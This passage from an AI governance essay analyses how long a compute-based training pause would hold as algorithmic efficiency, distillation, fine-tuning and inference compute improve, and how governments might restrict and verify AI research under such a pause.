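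Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Scher measures catch-up, meaning how quickly developers can reproduce an existing capability. Catch-up is fast partly because of distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of the compute. Ho points out that distillation does not let a developer go beyond the best existing model without more compute. This suggests that the highest rates apply to capabilities that existing models already have, and that a pause would erode more slowly if it began before anyone had trained a dangerous model.

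A second possible source of delay is that some algorithms help only at large scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed recent innovations from small models one at a time and measured how much more compute training then needed. Most innovations reduced compute by less than a factor of two, and everything they tested reduced it by less than a factor of 10 in total, whereas Ho and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain came from two changes whose benefit grows with compute. One was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, which underlies today's language models. The other was a better balance between model size and training data. They estimate that a decade of progress may have reduced the compute needed by a factor of only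 20 at 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than the gain from better hardware, but by a factor of 3,360 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, or a factor of about 2.1 a year.

The draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is far above the scale at which Gundlach and colleagues found the large gains, so developers below the limit could still use all the algorithms in the study. The limit would hold back algorithmic progress only if some future algorithms pay off solely above it. The study's evidence is also thin, since its largest experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP and the researchers extrapolated the rest.

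*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers a simple version of the idea:

*C = min(A, T) · T*

*C* is capability, *A* is the quality of algorithms and *T* is training compute. Once *A* exceeds *T*, better algorithms add nothing until compute grows, so a cap on *T* would eventually stop progress. The paper then gives a reason to doubt that progress would stop. Researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they were scaling up, and under a cap they would have good reason to look for algorithms that suit the cap.

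Davidson (2026) argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that how much scale matters also depends on how developers measure progress. A comparison with a ten-year-old design includes a lot of progress that came from scaling. He thinks AI companies probably compare algorithms every few months, and those comparisons include much less progress from scaling.

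### How long a limit would last

Suppose a dangerous capability needs *R* operations today, the limit is *F*, and the requirement falls by a factor of *g* each year. After *t* years the requirement is *R/gᵗ*. It reaches the limit when:

*t = ln(R/F) / ln(g)*

The table applies this to two cases. In the first, the capability needs 100 times more compute than the law allows. In the second, it needs 10,000 times more than an unmonitored cluster can supply.

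| Yearly gain *g* | Years until a legal run is enough (*R/F* = 100) | Years until an unmonitored cluster is enough (*R/F* = 10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 6.2 | 12.4 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 16 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 60 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

These ratios are realistic. The draft treaty's limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the maximum that Anthropic gives for most of its 2026 models. If algorithms kept improving at the rates Barnett cites, a developer obeying the treaty could train a model as capable as one of those models after one to four years. Scharre similarly estimated in 2024 that a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028 would match one of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024.

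The second column corresponds to 10²² FLOP, which 16 H100 chips, the largest cluster the treaty leaves unmonitored, could perform in about a week. In a year, the same chips could perform about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, or 1/200 of 10²⁶. A violator would have to wait 4.8 years at *g* = 3, or 1.3 years at *g* = 60, before starting a year-long run that could succeed.

A stricter limit adds less time than one might expect, because the added time grows only with the logarithm of the reduction. Lowering the limit tenfold adds 2.1 years if the yearly gain *g* is 3, one year if it is 10, and about seven months if it is 60. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but to forbid the same capability they would have to divide it by *g* every year. They would also have to inspect smaller and smaller clusters, which would multiply the inspectors' work. Barnett thinks compute-based governance would probably become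 infeasible at some point, for example if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

The formula gives a rough idea of the time available, not a forecast. Nobody knows *R* for a capability that no model has yet shown, and past values of *g* may not hold in the future. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of Transformers improves by 63 percent a year when compared with LSTMs but not at all when compared with a slightly simpler Transformer. If *g* fell sharply during a pause, the limit would last much longer, so the effect of a pause on algorithm research matters a great deal.

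### Whether fixed thresholds are still useful

Sara Hooker, then head of Cohere's research lab, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast, and that thresholds as governments now use them are shortsighted and likely to fail. Small models often outperform much larger ones from a year or two earlier, and developers can improve a model after training or let it use more compute during inference. She recommended thresholds that adjust as the field changes, combined with other measures of risk.

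Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended a narrower use in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They agreed that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk and should not by itself determine what a developer must do. Its advantage is that regulators can measure it, even before training starts. They recommended using a compute threshold as a first filter to select models for closer examination, and updating it over time.

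The two positions disagree less than they appear to, because Heim and Koessler use the threshold to select models for evaluation, not to separate safe models from dangerous ones. If it selects a harmless model, the developer loses some time on evaluations. A pause relies on the threshold far more heavily, since everything below it is legal and everything above it is forbidden. Their defence of thresholds therefore does not apply to a pause.

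Regular reviews would help whether the limit is used for reporting or for a pause. California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting in 2027, whether to update the law's definitions. A year's delay is tolerable for a reporting rule, but if algorithms improve tenfold in a year, a pause limit that was right at one review would be ten times too high by the next.

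Reviewers would also have to decide whether to raise, lower or keep the threshold. Scharre suggests raising it if the aim is to cover only the most advanced models, and lowering it if models at the present threshold turn out to be dangerous. He also sees a case for keeping it fixed, which would slow the spread of the most powerful models. If frontier models reach 10²⁸ FLOP in the late 2020s, developers held to 10²⁶ would need about five more years of algorithmic progress to match them. This reasoning applies only if someone is allowed to train those frontier models.

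Another MIT paper, *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), by Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson, challenges the idea that leaders stay ahead even without a pause. It argues that each increase in compute improves performance by less than the one before, so developers with small budgets eventually come close to the leaders, even if the leaders' budgets grow much faster. This can be consistent with the same group's finding that large developers gain more from new algorithms, because that finding measures gains in compute saved, while *Meek Models* measures them in performance. A very large saving in compute may make only a small difference to what models can do.

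If the meek models argument is right, rules aimed only at the largest training runs will cover a shrinking share of the dangerous models, with or without a pause. Pilz and colleagues allow for this, noting that rapidly diminishing returns would act much like a performance ceiling. The evidence so far does not show when that would happen, which depends on whether the capabilities that worry governments improve smoothly with performance or appear only past some level that small developers take years to reach.

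## Algorithm research and open-weight models outside a training limit

A training limit would last longer if it also slowed the search for better algorithms. It might, because researchers usually test their ideas by training models. But much of this research takes little compute, and people can also improve models whose weights are already public.

### How much compute algorithm research needs

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute past innovations had required. He began with two leading open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and the earlier models they were based on, because their developers had described the training in detail. He listed 36 pre-training innovations used in these models. For each innovation, he estimated the total operations needed to train all the models in the paper that introduced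 it, and recorded the combined speed of the hardware.

The two measures can differ widely. Testing ZeRO, a method for spreading a model's memory needs across many chips, took almost no operations but needed hardware as fast as about 50 H100s. The Transformer took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on eight older chips that together were less than a tenth as fast as one H100. A quarter of the innovations took a negligible number of operations. Many of these were faster ways to do the same calculation, so checking them did not require training a whole model.

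Barnett then counted how many innovations would have been possible under various compute caps. Capping total operations at the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would still have allowed about half of them, as would capping hardware at eight H100s. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He thinks the count overstates their effect, since researchers short of compute could run their chips for longer or abandon weak ideas sooner.

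A training limit would be looser than the caps in Barnett's study because it applies to each run separately, whereas his totals cover all the experiments in a paper. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, reports that about half of the innovations Barnett studied took less than roughly 10²¹ FLOP, which the 16 H100s that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored could perform in about 17 hours.

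However, among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the number of operations used grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the median such innovation would take 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, on hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. A pause that began today might therefore obstruct more research than the historical count suggests. But part of the growth probably occurred because researchers had more compute available, not because they needed more. Barnett's estimates also leave out failed experiments and most later tests at larger scale, so they understate the compute developers used.

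### What a count of innovations leaves out

Barnett's count gives every innovation the same weight, so it cannot show whether the half that a cap allows produced most of the progress or very little of it. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, estimated the size of several innovations by their compute-equivalent gain:

*gain = compute needed with the old method ÷ compute needed with the new method, for equal performance*

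The researchers call an innovation compute-independent if it helps about equally at every scale, and compute-dependent if most of its benefit appears only in large training runs. They took most of their estimates from earlier papers, then tested some innovations on two small language models. A gain below 1 means the innovation made training less efficient.

| Innovation | Type | Estimate from earlier papers | Test with 50 million parameters | Test with 110 million parameters |
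|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Dependent | 20–50 | – | – |
| Mixture of experts (only part of the model processes each word) | Dependent | 7–11 | – | – |
| Sparse attention (the model compares each word with only some of the others) | Dependent | 4.8–7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Rotary embeddings (a way to encode word order) | Independent | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation (keeps values inside the network in a steady range) | Independent | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |

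The compute-dependent innovations have by far the largest estimated gains. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, an article about the same study, which he co-authored, Josephson (2025) estimates that they account for perhaps 99 percent of the historical total. He expects hardware controls to slow progress but not halt it.

The experiments support this only weakly. Sparse attention did better in the larger model but gave no benefit, so the claim that it helps at scale depends on the earlier papers. The highest estimate for mixture of experts comes from comparing DeepSeek-V3 with a Llama model that differed in many other ways, and Gundlach and colleagues use a gain of only 2. The supposedly independent innovations also helped less in the larger model. Layer normalisation, rotary embeddings and a faster implementation of attention together gave a gain of 3.5 in the smaller model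 and 1.8 in the larger one.

Researchers can discover an innovation at small scale even if its benefits appear only at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the switch to the Transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352 at the scale of 2023 models. Yet 16 H100s could repeat all the experiments in the original Transformer paper in about 42 minutes. A cap would not have prevented that discovery, though researchers might not have recognized its importance. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an algorithm could even perform worse than its rivals in small tests but better at large scale.

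Josephson suspects that experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100s are enough to identify promising compute-dependent ideas. The draft treaty would put clusters of that size under inspection and require approval for individual runs above 10²² FLOP. It could therefore slow this research, but mainly because inspectors would refuse permission for experiments, not because the experiments would exceed the training limit.

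Better training data is another source of progress that needs little compute to develop. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined training methods and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, compared with 3.7 for newer methods. They caution that careful data selection may matter less for large models, and that better methods also made training large models possible.

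In a February 2026 article for Epoch AI, Ho observed that frontier AI capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data is the more likely explanation. Developers still had growing amounts of compute for experiments, so this is only partial evidence of how capabilities would change during a pause.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes progress at the frontier mainly to a nearly 5,000-fold increase in training compute. Shared algorithmic improvements raised efficiency 7.5-fold, and technical progress mattered most below the frontier. The study excludes reasoning models, but if the pattern holds for them, a pause would block the main source of frontier progress while smaller developers could still make much of the progress they make now.

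### Restrictions on research

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett argues that governments would probably need to restrict some AI research if they wanted a pause to last more than a few months. If efficiency rises tenfold a year, the compute needed for a dangerous model falls by two-thirds in six months. *Article VIII* of an online version of MIRI's draft treaty lists four kinds of research to restrict:

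- better methods for creating frontier models, if they improve capabilities or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use
- training methods for scattered or consumer hardware
- approaches to AI other than machine learning
- advances in making AI chips

Scher and colleagues want the restrictions to be as narrow as possible so that safe, specialised AI can continue to improve, but the list is broader than that aim suggests. The first item could cover work that only makes existing models cheaper to run, and the third covers whole fields before anyone knows whether they are dangerous.

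*Article IX* would require governments to penalise violations and set up a secure way for researchers to report forbidden discoveries they make by accident. Inspectors could also interview researchers.

Scher examines 28 ways to verify or support such rules. He expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective at finding secret projects. One model for rewarding whistleblowers is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. For known AI companies, he favours software that reviews code and reports only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets. Inspectors could also check large training runs for unfamiliar algorithms. A secret group might still invent a better algorithm on a few chips, but it would risk exposure by using it on a monitored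 cluster.

The main weakness is research on small, hidden clusters. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s in the world. He relies partly on deterrence, and his estimate, which he calls speculative, is that criminal penalties and lost investment would reduce work on frontier AI to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level. If progress fell in proportion to effort, a reduction to 10 percent would turn a tenfold yearly efficiency gain into one of about 26 percent, and a hundredfold gain would take 20 years instead of two. Progress would probably fall less than effort, since researchers often duplicate each other's work. Even so, the calculation shows why advocates of a long pause care so much about slowing research. Tightening the training limit a hundredfold would add only two years at the tenfold rate.

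AI systems that can do research would weaken the restrictions. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, few enough for governments to monitor. A secret project now needs both experts and chips, but if AI could replace the experts, the project would need only chips. Governments could more easily justify closely monitoring AI systems than people, but the systems are easy to copy and harder to find.

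AI-assisted algorithm research would already be a problem for a pause that began today. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made better AI research decisions than human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for the 2025 Claude models. By the paper's rough calculation, AI progress could keep accelerating without more people or compute only if each one-point rise on Epoch AI's capabilities index increased research productivity by at least 15 percent. The paper estimates that the actual increase is about 9 percent and growing. If that is right, AI researchers with a fixed amount of compute would still make progress, but at a declining rate.

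Scher suggests preventing the development of models that can do AI research, for example by limiting code to 5 percent of a model's training data. This would not affect existing models, so inspectors would have to check whether people were using those models for forbidden research, which is possible only on monitored chips.

The restrictions would also seriously burden scientific research. Researchers in affected fields might have to register their plans, submit results for review before publication, and use work devices with monitoring software. There are precedents in nuclear research, where American law classifies weapon designs by default, but computer scientists are used to publishing openly. Officials would also have to predict where a line of research might lead, which is difficult. Scher warns that governments could misuse the system for political repression, surveillance or the suppression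 of legitimate research. He is uncertain how easily countries could verify compliance.

### What people can do with a released model

A training limit affects the uses of an open-weight model very unevenly.

| Use | What it provides | Whether a training limit applies |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model | Its existing capabilities | No |
| Fine-tuning (further training of the same model) | New skills, or the removal of safeguards | Only if the limit covers further training and the run is large enough |
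| Distillation (training another model on its outputs) | Similar capabilities in a smaller model | Only if the new model's training run is large enough |
| Spending more compute on each answer | Better results on difficult problems | No |

The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. Scher roughly estimates that the methods known to the open-source community are also "perhaps several months behind the frontier". Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 could hold such a model. The draft treaty's unmonitored cluster of 16 could therefore run it, with some memory left for the calculations. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the cost of running open models by about a factor of three each year, and attributes most of this to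 distillation.

Fine-tuning can greatly improve a model. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and 18 months of improvement came from further training alone. OpenAI used large and growing amounts of compute, so this does not show what a small group could achieve. The draft treaty would cap further training at 10²³ FLOP, about 3 percent of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. A hidden cluster of 16 H100s could reach that cap in about 72 days, and removing a model's safeguards takes far less compute than the cap allows.

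How distillation affects a training limit depends on which compute regulators count. Ho notes that estimates of training compute usually include only the small model, not the larger model that produced its training data. If developers could distil modern models for 3 percent of the original compute, as with DistilBERT, they could nearly match a model trained with about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP while staying within 10²⁴.

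Extra inference compute can partly replace training by letting a model reason for longer, or produce many answers and select the best. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that a capability that would otherwise need 10²⁶ FLOP of training might need only 10²⁴ with enough inference. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but a reduction that large would bring the capability within the draft treaty's limit. Each further improvement usually takes several times more compute, so a small cluster could answer a few questions this way but not millions. Barnett thinks dangerous amounts of inference may be feasible only on large clusters, which inspectors would already be monitoring.

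Governments could regulate inference through the companies that provide it. Ansari rated 20 ways to do this and found that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use. But these controls depend largely on the provider's cooperation, and someone who runs an open-weight model on their own chips does not need a provider.

### Whether a pause could still help

Shavit argues for regulating training because a rule at that stage applies before there are any weights to copy. This argument would hold initially for a pause that began today, since nobody could release a much stronger model without first training it. People could still improve the models already in circulation, but at first they would be working from today's capabilities with limited compute. The protection would fade as better algorithms made stronger models possible within the limit.

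Barnett argues that the pause has to come before anyone creates a dangerous model. He thinks releasing one would be almost impossible to reverse, since thousands of people might download it. Nobody knows in advance which model will be the first dangerous one, so he recommends acting early.

A training pause that starts today is early enough only if no existing model is catastrophically dangerous. Barnett assumes this, but the assumption is strong because he counts models that someone could modify to cause catastrophic harm, or that could substantially help to develop a more dangerous successor. A released model therefore has to remain safe after fine-tuning, with heavy use of inference, and with algorithms that nobody has invented yet. If today's open-weight models do not meet that standard, a training pause is too late to contain them, and governments would have to monitor even small clusters,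 which Barnett thinks may be prohibitively difficult.

If only the strongest closed models fall short, a pause could still help, provided their weights stay secret. A training limit would not stop a company from publishing a model it had already trained. Governments would also need rules on releasing weights and much better security against theft. Scher doubts that corporate security could withstand a well-resourced state.

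Sastry and colleagues, like Pilz and colleagues, instead suggest that those who control the most compute protect society against capabilities that will eventually spread. Under a pause, these defenders would not get stronger models, but they would still have far more chips to run today's closed ones. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 6,250 times as many as a cluster of 16, and could run many copies of a model for long periods to find software vulnerabilities. Their advantage in chips would last even if open-weight models became as good as the closed ones. It would help most where more searching leads directly to a fix that people can install quickly.

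Defenders could do this only if the large data centres kept running. If governments switched chips off because they could not verify how the chips were being used, which Barnett suggests as a last resort, defenders would lose this compute too, while anyone with a hidden cluster could keep using the released models.
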